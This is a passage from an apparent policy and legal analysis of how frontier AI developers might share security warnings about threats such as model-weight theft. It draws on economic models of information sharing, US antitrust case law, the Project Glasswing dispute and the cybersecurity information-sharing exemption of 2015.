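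Written reports also create evidence. If a thief steals customer data from C in June, the customers' lawyers may ask for C's messages to other developers and find one from March describing the weakness the thief used. Some statutes protect shared security information, but C's lawyers would have to decide quickly whether a message qualifies. A message might also trigger a duty to notify a regulator, which is why the Frontier Model Forum wants to keep sharing separate from reporting.

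Finally, C may trust A's management but not everyone who works there. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about Google's AI computing systems while secretly working with companies in China. A similar insider at one company in a sharing group could pass on warnings from all the others. Suppose, as an invented figure, that each reader of a report has an independent 0.5% chance of working for a foreign state. If ten people at C read it, the chance that at least one does is about 5%. With ten readers at each of six companies, the chance rises to about 26%.

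### Two models of sharing between competitors

C might also keep quiet because it can receive A's warnings without sending any of its own. Gordon and colleagues show that this temptation can ruin a sharing agreement even if nothing leaks. In their model, two companies each decide how much to spend on security, and each benefits from the part of the other's spending that is shared with it. Shared information can replace a company's own spending, since A need not pay to discover something B has already told it. They assume that neither company gains when a thief robs the other.

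In the simplest case, a dollar of shared spending protects a company as well as a dollar the company spends on itself. In a hypothetical example, companies A and B would each spend $10 million a year without an agreement, and an agreement would require each to share half of what its spending produces.

| Who shares | A spends | B spends | Protection each one gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
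| Both | $6.7 million | $6.7 million | $10 million |
| Only B | $5 million | $10 million | $10 million |

Sharing saves companies A and B a third of their budgets each without reducing their protection. But A saves even more if it stops sharing while B continues. B then has to raise its spending back to $10 million, and half of that spending benefits A. B gets nothing in return, so even a small cost of sharing would make it stop too, and both companies would again spend $10 million each. Gordon and colleagues conclude that, without extra incentives, companies that can choose how much to share will share nothing.

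In other versions of the model, sharing always lowers a company's total expected cost, including losses from theft, but it can make the company more or less secure. The company may cut its own security spending so much that theft becomes more likely. A and B should therefore not assume that their warnings will make C harder to steal from, since C might respond by moving security engineers to other work.

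Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member for the others' losses. Suppose a theft would cost member B $1 billion, and B would face a 5% risk of theft if every member spent and shared the right amount. The sharing center pays member A a fixed $50 million and charges it $1 billion if B is robbed, so at a 5% risk the payments cancel out on average. If A withholds a warning and B's risk rises to 8%, A loses $30 million on average. The charge goes to the center, so B still bears its own loss and has no reason to relax its security. Frontier developers would struggle to use this scheme, because the center would need to know how likely each theft was and what it cost, and a state that steals model weights will try to hide the theft.

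Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful result by including customers and prices. In their model, two companies, A and B, sell competing products. They first choose how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, then set their prices. If A shares, it may lose customers because of leaks. But B's customers become more confident in B's product, because B can learn from A's experience.

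A benefits from this indirectly, because stronger demand lets B raise its price, which lets A charge more as well. A gains more from softer price competition when the products are closer substitutes, so fiercer competition can lead to more sharing. In this model, sharing by one company also encourages the other to share and invest more. The companies still share less than would be best for society, and part of their reward comes from customers paying higher prices. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore want the law to let companies coordinate on security but stop them from colluding on prices.

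The models differ on whether sharing encourages or discourages spending on security, mainly because Gal-Or and Ghose assume that one company's sharing increases demand for the other's product. Without that effect, neither company in their model shares anything.

This assumption seems doubtful for frontier developers. A bank choosing between developers A and B won't know about a confidential warning that A sent B last week. It might know that both belong to a sharing group, but that gives the developers a reason to join, not to share much once they are members. Like nuclear operators, developers have a stake in one another's security, since one company's failure could hurt the whole industry. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that self-interested developers will take too little care, because much of the harm from a failure would fall on their competitors.

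Gal-Or and Ghose also find that companies share less when security costs grow with sales. A shared technique then lowers the rival's cost per sale, so the rival can cut its prices. The cost of monitoring customers' requests grows this way, while the cost of guarding model weights mostly does not. By this logic, developers should be more willing to share ways of guarding weights than ways of spotting misuse. The Forum's published examples suggest the opposite, so other motives probably matter more.

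One such motive may be the desire to lead the market. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three developers that each count only their own share of a danger they all create. In the model, removing the prize for commercial leadership closes more than 90% of the gap between racing and coordination, or 39% if the developers already count the whole danger. The model is about the pace of research, not security, but it suggests that solving the free-rider problem would still leave developers with strong reasons to compete.

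### When sharing pays

Naghizadeh and Liu treat information sharing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone cooperated. In an invented example, two rivals, A and B, each have a warning worth $10 million to the other. Sending it costs the sender $4 million in staff time, exposed secrets and the risk of leaks.

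| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | Each gains $6 million | A loses $4 million, B gains $10 million |
| **A withholds** | A gains $10 million, B loses $4 million | Neither gains anything |

If B shares, A gets $10 million by withholding and $6 million by sharing. If B withholds, A gets nothing by withholding and loses $4 million by sharing. A therefore does better by withholding in both cases, and so does B. Both withhold and get nothing, although each would have had $6 million if both had shared.

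The result can change if the developers expect to deal with each other again. Suppose each shares until the other withholds, and then stops for good. A can withhold and gain $10 million once, or share and gain $6 million in this exchange and each later one. If there is always a 40% chance of another exchange, sharing brings A an average of $6 million ÷ (1 − 0.4), or $10 million, the same as withholding. Above 40%, sharing is better. A developer that expects to be far ahead of its rivals next year might put the chance below 40% and stop sharing now.

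This calculation assumes that A notices at once when B withholds, but A can't tell from B's silence whether B has found nothing or is hiding something. If B could withhold three times before A noticed, the chance of another exchange would have to be at least 74% to keep B sharing.

Naghizadeh and Liu show that a monitor checking whether members share honestly can support nearly full sharing, even if it sometimes makes mistakes, as long as the companies care enough about future exchanges. Without a monitor, companies can achieve something similar by telling one another whom they suspect of withholding. An assessor that already audits C could act as the monitor by comparing C's incident records with what C has reported to the group. However, Naghizadeh and Liu treat each company's security spending as fixed, so their model leaves out the temptation to cut spending that Gordon and colleagues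 describe.

Because the monitor can make mistakes, a temporary suspension would also be a more sensible punishment than ending the agreement for good. If the monitor wrongly accuses each honest company in 5% of exchanges, and a single accusation ends the agreement, A and B would stop sharing after about ten exchanges on average even though neither had cheated.

A reciprocity rule could work faster. A sharing center could hold each company's warning until the other company had sent one too. B could then no longer collect $10 million without sharing, and would have to choose between sharing, which is worth $6 million, and staying out, which is worth nothing. The center would also need to judge whether B's warning was useful, since B could meet a simple quota by sending a list of worthless network addresses.

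An intermediary that removes names from warnings reduces the cost of sharing them, at least in a group too large for members to guess the sender. If $3 million of the $4 million cost comes from others knowing who sent the warning, anonymity reduces the cost to $1 million. A company still does slightly better by withholding in a single exchange, but sharing is now worthwhile as long as the chance of another exchange exceeds 10%. But members can't punish a company for withholding if they don't know who sends warnings, so the intermediary should keep its own record of contributions.

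### Protecting what members share

Companies planning a merger often need to examine each other's prices and costs while they are still competitors. Many use a clean team, a small group that sees the sensitive details and passes on only its conclusions. Developers could do the same with security reports. If developer A reported an attempt to steal a new training method, the clean team would read the full report and write developer C's engineers a detection rule that doesn't mention the method. The team's members would then stay out of model development for perhaps a year.

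A clean team also limits the danger from insiders. In the earlier example, if two people at each of six companies read a report instead of ten at each, the chance that at least one reader works for a foreign state falls from 26% to about 6%. But C would have to give up two good engineers who could otherwise work on its models.

Members can also promise not to exploit what they learn, as the Forum's members do by accepting a list of permitted uses. Such a promise is more credible if breaking it carries a large penalty. Suppose C could earn $3 million by using A's admission in a sales pitch, and A had a 20% chance of finding out. The penalty would have to exceed $15 million for C to expect to lose money. A smaller penalty might be enough if C also expected to lose access to future warnings.

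### A weak member with little to offer

Reciprocity works poorly if C's security team rarely discovers anything. Suppose C's warnings are worth only $2 million to A, while A's warnings still cost A $4 million to send. A would lose $2 million in every exchange, so it would not share just because it expected more exchanges. A strict reciprocity rule would cut C off from the warnings it needs most.

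But A also benefits when C becomes harder to steal from, because a thief is then less likely to get a model almost as good as A's. If that benefit is worth $5 million to A, A gains $1 million by warning C even if C never sends anything back. A should therefore care more about whether C acts on its warnings than whether C sends warnings in return. A could ask C to repair serious flaws by a deadline, accept an audit or let a joint center search its records.

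B would benefit from C's improvement too, so A and B might each wait for the other to help. They could avoid this by splitting the cost of a center that sends C warnings. Preliminary work by Gal-Or and Ghose suggests that if one company is better at using shared information, it may have less reason to share than the other does. A might therefore be more reluctant to share, even though it has the most to teach.

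### Distrust among AI developers

The clearest public example of distrust came in August 2025, when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. According to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025), Anthropic had found OpenAI's engineers using its coding tool to test GPT-5 before release. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI called the tests standard industry practice and said Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models.

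The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that OpenAI compared Claude with its own models on coding and creative writing, as well as on sensitive subjects such as self-harm. The same tests could help OpenAI make GPT-5 safer and find where Claude was the better product. A security agreement that permits only safety uses would face the same problem, because the recipient can often find a safety reason for something that also helps it compete.

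Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Later that month, the two companies published the results of safety tests on each other's models. Those tests had begun before the dispute, so publishing the results is only modest evidence that companies can keep cooperating during a commercial dispute.

Some developers also avoid promising to share information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI 25% for its policy on sharing information with other companies and governments, largely because the policy said what xAI "may" do instead of what it would do. The passages quoted in the assessment mention outside testers, government agencies and the police, but not rival developers. This could reflect legal caution as much as distrust.

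The strongest evidence of cooperation is the effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to detect distillation, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) called a "rare collaboration". But their willingness to share information about distillation is weak evidence that they would share what they know about attempts to steal weights. A list of fraudulent accounts reveals more about the distiller than about the company that compiled it, whereas a company that reported a break-in would expose its own weaknesses and might lose customers to a rival.

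Project Glasswing is more encouraging in one respect, because Anthropic gave competitors, including Google and Microsoft, early access to a powerful model. But those companies can use the model without telling Anthropic about break-ins at their own data centers. There appears to be no public case of a developer choosing not to warn a rival about weight theft. Outsiders would probably never hear of one, so it is hard to know how often this happens.

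## How US antitrust law judges an agreement among rivals

Developers that share warnings must do so without breaking Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 statute at the center of US antitrust law. Section 1 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would prohibit most business contracts, because a company that promises its output to one customer can't sell the same output to another. In 1911 the Supreme Court therefore limited the act to unreasonable restraints. Courts now ask whether rivals made an agreement and, if so, whether it unreasonably limits competition.

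### What counts as an agreement

A company that acts alone can't violate Section 1. If developer A delays a model because its own security team is worried, and developer B sees the delay and decides to wait too, neither has made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers complained that regional telephone companies had stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each company could have had its own reasons for staying out, and the customers had not alleged enough facts to suggest an agreement.

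Rivals can agree without signing anything or even meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator asked eight film distributors to make other cinemas charge a minimum ticket price. It sent them all the same letter, which named all eight as recipients. Each distributor could lose business by doing this alone, but they largely went along, and the Supreme Court held that these facts were enough to show an agreement.

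OpenAI's charter illustrates the difference between acting alone and agreeing. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead argues that a promise to stop competing could be purely unilateral, but the other project would presumably have to consent to OpenAI's help. Carrying out the whole promise might therefore create an agreement to limit output.

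Public statements can also become evidence. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) reports that four consumers based a complaint against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on the companies' public statements. A developer that says it will slow down if its rivals do takes a bigger antitrust risk than one that only announces its own delay.

Companies can't avoid Section 1 by acting through a joint organization. In *American Needle v. NFL* (2010), the National Football League's teams licensed their logos through a company they controlled together. The Supreme Court held that the company's licensing decisions were joint action by the teams, which competed with one another. A court would probably take the same view of a Frontier Model Forum rule that binds its members.

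### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Courts condemn certain agreements under the per se rule because experience has shown that they almost always harm competition. These include agreements among rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or limit how much they produce. The Justice Department can prosecute such agreements as crimes, with prison terms of up to ten years for individuals and fines that can exceed $100 million for companies.

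An agreement can look like price fixing and still fall outside the per se rule. In the 1970s, thousands of composers licensed their music through two organizations, each of which sold broadcasters the right to use its whole catalog for one fee. CBS called this illegal price fixing and a joint refusal to deal (Picker, 2025). In 1979, the Supreme Court refused to condemn the arrangement automatically, partly because no composer could have offered such a license alone.

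Courts also tend to be more lenient toward an ancillary restraint, a restriction that a legitimate joint project reasonably needs. If A and B pay for a joint monitoring center, they can probably agree not to use its records to win each other's customers. An agreement on chatbot prices would not become ancillary just because they signed it at the same meeting. In its *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asked federal enforcers to clarify how they apply this doctrine.

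Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason. Its classic statement comes from a 1918 case about a Chicago grain exchange that limited the prices members could offer after the day's trading. As *What Is the Question?* recounts, Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a court should consider facts including the history of the restriction, its actual or probable effect, the problem it was meant to solve and the reason for choosing that remedy.

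Modern courts proceed in a more definite order. Suppose A, B and C agree to use only security assessors from a joint list, and an assessor they excluded sues.

1. The assessor must show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising the price of security assessments. Its own lost business is not enough. It can use direct evidence of harm, or show that the developers have enough market power for harm to be likely.
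2. If it succeeds, the developers must show that the list also benefits competition. They might argue that excluding lenient assessors lets customers rely on the certificates when they compare models.
3. The assessor can answer that a less restrictive rule would achieve the same benefit, such as admitting anyone who passes a practical test.
4. If it can't show this, the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

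Plaintiffs usually lose at step 1. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court cited a count of rule-of-reason cases decided since 1977, about 90% of which ended because the plaintiff failed to show substantial harm. These odds favor developers, but the International Center for Law & Economics notes that such cases are expensive, slow and often unpredictable. Courts sometimes use a shorter "quick look" when the likely harm is obvious to anyone with a basic understanding of economics.

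### Who can sue

The Justice Department can bring civil and criminal cases, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil ones. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents or under their own states' laws. Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust cases.

A private plaintiff who wins receives three times its losses, plus legal fees. If an unlawful agreement between companies A, B and C made customers overpay by $100 million, the damages would be $300 million. The customers could collect all of it from A, and federal law would not let A make B and C pay their shares.

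Other rules limit these suits. Under federal law, usually only customers who bought directly from a member of the agreement can recover overcharges, though many states also let indirect buyers recover. A rival that sues must show that its loss came from reduced competition. If A's warning makes B's product safer and B then wins C's customers, C can't recover damages because it lost those customers to stronger competition.

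Companies also have less official advice than they used to. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The Justice Department (2026) asked for public comments on new ones by April 24, and the FTC named information sharing as one of the subjects that might need guidance. The agencies had issued no replacement by July, according to a newsletter, AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*.

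### When sharing information becomes illegal

Rivals can break antitrust law by exchanging information even if they never agree on a price. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the makers of about 90% of the cardboard boxes shipped from plants in the Southeast told one another, on request, what they charged particular customers. Each remained free to offer a lower price, but a company that knew a rival's price usually matched it. The Supreme Court found a violation because the exchange had kept prices within a narrow range. The Court stressed that a few large sellers dominated the market, that their boxes were interchangeable and that buyers would not order many more if the price fell.

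*United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) involved plasterboard makers who phoned competitors to check the prices those competitors had offered a customer. The Court said that exchanging prices is not always harmful and can make a market more competitive. A court should therefore consider the industry's structure and the kind of information the companies exchange.

*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) shows which kinds of information sharing carry the most antitrust risk. An employee alleged that 14 oil and petrochemical companies had shared detailed salary data through surveys and meetings, and had used it to hold down pay. The companies earned 80% to 90% of the industry's revenue. A trial judge dismissed the case, but a federal appeals court revived it. The appeals court was more concerned about current or future figures than old ones, data about a few companies than broad averages, and secret data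 than figures that employees could also see.

There are only a few frontier developers, an important similarity to the companies in these cases. But their models are less interchangeable than boxes, and prices and products change quickly, which should make coordination harder.

### Setting standards and excluding a rival

Security standards can help competition by letting customers compare products, but the companies that write a standard can use it against a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep a plastic alternative out of an influential electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic, rather than relying on their argument that burning plastic could release toxic fumes. Plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded the plastic conduit maker $3.8 million in damages,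 before tripling. The Supreme Court upheld liability and warned that standard-setters need procedures to stop members' financial interests from distorting the result.

A group boycott is an agreement among competitors to deny a rival something it needs to compete. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) concerned a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office supply retailers that expelled a member without a hearing. The expelled store could still buy from the cooperative but lost the yearly rebate members received. The Supreme Court said the per se rule should not apply unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something stores needed to compete effectively. The lack of a hearing did not by itself make the expulsion illegal.

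An earlier case involved an arrangement more like a threat feed. The Associated Press, a news cooperative owned by newspapers, made it much harder for a member's local competitors to join and barred members from sharing AP stories with them. In 1945 the Supreme Court held that these rules violated the Sherman Act, even though newspapers could survive without the service. A dominant group that shares valuable information therefore has to be careful about whom it excludes.

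### Is safety a defense?

The National Society of Professional Engineers prohibited its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court accepted that this might sometimes happen but rejected the defense. The Court reasoned that Congress had chosen competition, so an industry that wants an exception must ask Congress.

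Safety can still matter under the decision. Developers could argue that a security certificate helps competition by letting customers compare products they can't inspect themselves. They would probably fail if they argued that they should compete less because competition makes companies careless. That argument is close to the reason many people want developers to slow down together.

The US government has also accused rivals of using joint work on a public problem to slow its solution. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls and had coordinated when to install them. According to the complaint, the carmakers told California that they could not fit exhaust controls until the 1967 models. They did so a year earlier, after the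 state approved devices from independent manufacturers.

The companies settled later that year through a consent decree, without admitting guilt. The decree barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls, restricted what technical information they could exchange, and required them to license certain patents for free. The case is weak legal precedent because no court decided whether the allegations were true. But it shows what enforcers fear, as does a later European case against German carmakers.

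The same problem could arise if A, B and C agreed to install a new protection for model weights in 2028. C might install it earlier than it otherwise would, but A might wait a year longer because it no longer feared falling behind. They could reduce this risk by making 2028 a deadline, so that each company could still move sooner.

### Six things the developers might do

No court appears to have ruled on any of the cases below, so the table contains predictions. It leaves out the protection that a 2014 policy statement and a 2015 statute give to some sharing of security information.

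| What A, B and C do | Likely legal test | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share an attacker's network address | Rule of reason | Very low |
| Share a list of accounts banned for distillation | Rule of reason | Fairly low if each decides whom to ban |
| Share the date of a coming training run | Rule of reason | High |
| Share security budgets | Rule of reason | Low for old averages, high for detailed plans |
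| Refuse C the threat feed until it passes an audit | Probably rule of reason | Moderate |
| Agree not to train larger models before reaching a security level | Possibly the per se rule | Very high |

If company A shares an attacker's network address with company B, B learns nothing about A's prices or plans, so a plaintiff would struggle to show any harm to competition. The antitrust risk would rise if A also shared business information, such as the fact that the attacker had reached the servers reserved for a product launch on March 4. It would also rise if the companies labeled a legitimate competitor's address as hostile and agreed to block it.

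**A list of banned accounts** is more sensitive because it names customers, but a 1925 Supreme Court case helps the developers. Cement makers had offered builders a fixed price for the cement needed on a particular job, and some builders ordered extra to profit if prices rose. The Court allowed the makers to share information about these orders because they were protecting themselves from fraud. By the same logic, A can probably tell C which accounts used false identities to copy A's model, as long as C investigates and decides for itself whether to ban them.

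If C instead agreed to ban every account on A's list, A would in effect be choosing C's customers. Some distillers are also competitors, so they could call the arrangement a boycott. A court would probably accept fraud prevention as a legitimate purpose, but the developers' case would be much weaker if the list included honest startups that had only compared several models. The developers could reduce the risk by recording the evidence for each ban, leaving out how much the customer spent, and giving people a way to correct mistakes.

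**The date of a coming training run** has a security use, because a joint monitoring center might want extra analysts on duty while C creates valuable new weights. But the date is secret, concerns the future and applies to a single company, all of which made information dangerous in *Todd*. If B learns that C won't start training until September, B may delay a price cut planned for June. Felstead similarly warns that sharing release dates could weaken competition without an explicit agreement.

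C could tell the date only to the center's staff and forbid them to pass it on. This would achieve the same security benefit, so if C told A and B directly, a plaintiff could point to it as a less restrictive alternative. The date is much less sensitive once the run is public. But if A, B and C discussed their dates to agree on who would train first, a court might condemn the agreement under the per se rule.

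**Security budgets** are cost information, which is usually competitively sensitive, though a total from two years ago reveals little. A breakdown of next year's spending could show how many people C plans to hire and what it expects to pay them. That would closely resemble the salary data in *Todd*, and the engineers could sue.

Sharing averages is safer than sharing each company's figures, but it protects those figures poorly in a small group. Suppose a third party reports that the three developers spend an average of $200 million on security. If A spends $300 million, it can work out that B and C spend $300 million between them. Federal health care guidance once protected certain surveys if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed, and no company supplied more than 25% of any figure. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice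 and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) notes that companies in other industries had relied on this guidance before the Biden administration withdrew it. The Forum's six members would meet the minimum of five, but a large member could easily exceed 25%. A and B may not need the figures, because an audit would better show whether C's defenses work.

**Refusing C the threat feed** raises the question in *Northwest Wholesale*. If C can buy similar warnings elsewhere, the other members can probably require an audit before sharing the feed, especially since a careless member could leak their reports. If A and B dominate the market and C can't protect its product without the feed, a court might apply the per se rule or find the refusal unlawful after a full analysis. The threat of losing the feed will therefore motivate C most when the feed is so valuable that withholding it is legally risky.

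A and B can improve their legal position by publishing the requirements in advance, meeting those requirements themselves and using an independent assessor. They could also keep sending C basic indicators while withholding the detailed reports that would do the most damage if leaked. This would protect C better and harm competition less. If they persuaded cloud companies to cut C off as well, their legal risk would rise sharply. In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed a suit to proceed from a gas burner maker whose product lacked an industry association's seal of approval. The maker claimed that its competitors had influenced the association's tests and that gas companies refused to supply gas for burners without the seal.

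**The pact on larger models** carries the greatest risk because it directly limits what each company develops. Felstead thinks a court could treat an agreement to pause as a limit on output and condemn it under the per se rule. An independent auditor and objective tests would give the developers an argument for the rule of reason, since courts are sometimes reluctant to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar arrangements. The developers would still have to show a benefit to competition, and under the engineers' case, safety alone might not count.

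The pact would delay the product until the protection was ready, whereas the carmakers allegedly agreed to delay the protection. That difference makes the pact easier to defend as policy, but customers would still wait longer for a better model. Lawfare also points out that a credible pause needs rules about what starts it, what ends it and who decides, and that those rules make it look more like a detailed agreement about when rivals may bring products to market.

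The risk would be much lower if each developer independently promised to meet a published security level and stayed free to change its mind. A certificate could also help if developers without one could still train and sell models. Felstead notes that companies that pause because a law requires it don't violate antitrust law. Informal encouragement from officials would not be enough. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected that defense when oil companies argued that the government had known about and approved their effort to support gasoline prices.

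### The dispute over Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing has already raised some of these questions. It began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws. The company did not release the model publicly because attackers could use it too. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software received access.

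Members could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 for each million tokens (small pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced. The partners would share information and best practices as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and donated $4 million to open-source security organizations.

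Later that month, Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that the project risked violating Section 1 (ProMarket, *Project Glasswing*). Her main legal arguments were that powerful companies were exchanging technical information in private, which could lead them to act alike at the expense of outsiders, and that a court might see the project as a joint refusal to deal, possibly illegal under the per se rule. Google could repair its browser before smaller rivals could repair theirs, and CrowdStrike could gain an advantage over smaller security companies.

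Singh also questioned how Anthropic chose the members, since OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were missing. She suspected the danger might be exaggerated. She pointed out that OpenAI had initially held back GPT-2 in 2019 as too dangerous, but the large-scale harm it feared did not follow. She proposed that Anthropic ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a planned collaboration. The department could examine how long access should stay exclusive and whether members were using the model only for security. It had quickly reviewed cooperation among medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic.

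No one appears to have published a direct reply to Singh, but antitrust doctrine and Anthropic's later conduct answer much of Singh's argument. Hovenkamp explains in *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* that, by default, a company may refuse to deal with rivals if it decides alone. Anthropic could therefore have kept Mythos Preview entirely to itself, and licensing it to some companies doesn't prove that those companies agreed to exclude others. The legal position would differ if, for example, Google had joined on the condition that other browser makers stayed out. Singh offers no evidence of such a condition, and Anthropic's announcements don't mention one.

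Hovenkamp adds that a dominant company faces stricter limits under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which covers monopolization. A Section 2 plaintiff would not need to prove an agreement, but would have to show that Anthropic had monopoly power, or came dangerously close to it, and used the refusal to exclude competitors. That would be hard to show if competitors could soon offer similar models. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many would have them within 6 to 12 months.

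The browser example is also weaker because Mozilla, which makes the competing browser Firefox, had access to the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Smaller browser makers may still not have had access.

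Anthropic has since widened access:

- In May it offered qualifying customers the tools that it and its partners had built for finding flaws, to use with its public models.
- In June it extended the project to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements first.
- In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced an expansion of its separate program for verified security teams.
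- On October 6 that program began offering three levels of access, for which qualifying security professionals could apply. Glasswing's members were to move into one of them.

These changes make a lasting exclusion harder to prove, but they don't entirely answer Singh. The roughly 50 early partners reported more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, so early access was clearly valuable. An excluded competitor could claim that it lost customers during the months it waited. Anthropic also still decides who qualifies.

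Whether Singh's concern about information sharing applies depends on what the partners tell one another. Reporting a flaw in a shared software library is similar to sharing an attacker's network address, and much less risky than discussing when each company will release a new product. Anthropic has not published detailed rules for distinguishing these two kinds of exchange.

The per se claim looks weak without evidence that the partners jointly kept competitors out. A rule-of-reason claim is more plausible, but the plaintiff would still have to show harm to competition as a whole, and the project also helped partners repair software that many other companies use. A business review letter could settle some of the uncertainty about information sharing. But as Singh acknowledges, the letter would not prevent the government from bringing a case later or an excluded company from suing for triple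 damages.

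## Legal protection that already exists in the United States

Agency guidance, such as a business review letter, doesn't bind courts or private plaintiffs. A statutory exemption is stronger because the conduct it covers doesn't violate antitrust law. In 2015, Congress created one for sharing threat indicators, but it will expire on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews it. Two older statutes could protect other kinds of joint work.

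### The 2014 statement and the letters around it

In October 2000, the Justice Department responded to a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organization for power companies, to exchange information on physical and computer security. EPRI promised that participants would not exchange prices or costs, or recommend vendors. The department said these limits should be enough to avoid any threat to competition, according to Mondaq's *DOJ and FTC Release Policy Statement on Antitrust Implications of Information Sharing*. The department added that the exchange could help competition if it made security cheaper and consumers benefited.

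The ban on vendor recommendations would limit developers that want to vet suppliers together. Developer A could warn developer C that a contractor's software has a flaw, but under EPRI's terms it could not recommend a better contractor.

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied the same reasoning to all industries in a joint policy statement. It covers the sharing of indicators, alerts and threat signatures (patterns that identify an attack). The agencies would judge such sharing under the rule of reason, and the Justice Department said that "properly designed" sharing was not likely to raise antitrust concerns. Bill Baer, then head of its Antitrust Division, called the question an "antitrust no-brainer", according to National Law Review. The shared information is usually very technical, so it reveals little about a company's prices or plans.

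The statement is less helpful for commercial information. Cadwalader's *DOJ and FTC Release Joint Antitrust Policy Statement Regarding Sharing of Cybersecurity* advises companies not to share confidential business information that might help them coordinate on price, output, quality, service or innovation. Innovation is the difficult one for frontier developers, because a warning about what an unreleased model can do also shows rivals how far its developer's research has progressed. The statement also leaves privacy law unchanged (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2014), so A still has to be careful with personal data.

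On October 2, 2014, the department applied the statement to a specific service in a letter described in National Law Review's *DOJ Issues First Business Review Letter Following Agencies’ Joint Policy Statements* (2014). A company called CyberPoint planned a platform where members would anonymously report attacks and ways to stop them, much as an ISAC's members do. The department said it did not intend to challenge the platform.

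Developers could request their own letter, but the department reviews only proposed conduct. The Frontier Model Forum could therefore ask about extending its sharing to nonmembers, but probably not about what its six members have done since March 2025. In September 2026 Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, alluded to the 2014 statement and said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq. Courts don't have to follow guidance in private and state cases, but they may find it persuasive.

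### What the 2015 exemption covers

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often called CISA 2015, though it is separate from the agency CISA) put much of this on a firmer footing. Its antitrust clause is in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*. Two or more private entities don't violate antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they give one another:

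- a cyber threat indicator
- a defensive measure, such as a rule that detects malware
- assistance in preventing, investigating or mitigating a cybersecurity threat

The exemption applies whether or not a government agency takes part, so the Forum's members can use it among themselves. It covers the federal antitrust laws, the FTC's power over unfair methods of competition, and state antitrust laws that are consistent with federal ones. The Act also overrides state laws that restrict the activities it authorizes. Under the U.S. Code's definitions, a nonprofit such as the Forum counts as a private entity, but a foreign power does not. Foreign powers include companies that a foreign government openly directs and controls, so an ordinary foreign developer could still take part.

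The exemption also covers assistance, so it is broader than the Act's name suggests. If company A lends company C an investigator during a break-in, both are probably exempt. A joint monitoring center also fits well, because the Act separately allows a company to monitor another's systems and run defensive measures on them with written consent. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability*, courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over monitoring or sharing that follows the Act's rules. Those rules don't allow members to break into an attacker's server and delete stolen weights, because a defensive measure can't destroy data on someone else's system without consent.

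The Act could also help with audits. In the earlier example, the assessor found a forgotten backup that 60 engineers could open. The Act defines security vulnerabilities to include weak procedures as well as faulty software, so the assessor could probably describe the backup to A and B under the exemption. A bare "pass" is less certain to qualify because it describes no vulnerability, though the companies could argue that the whole audit counts as assistance in preventing a threat.

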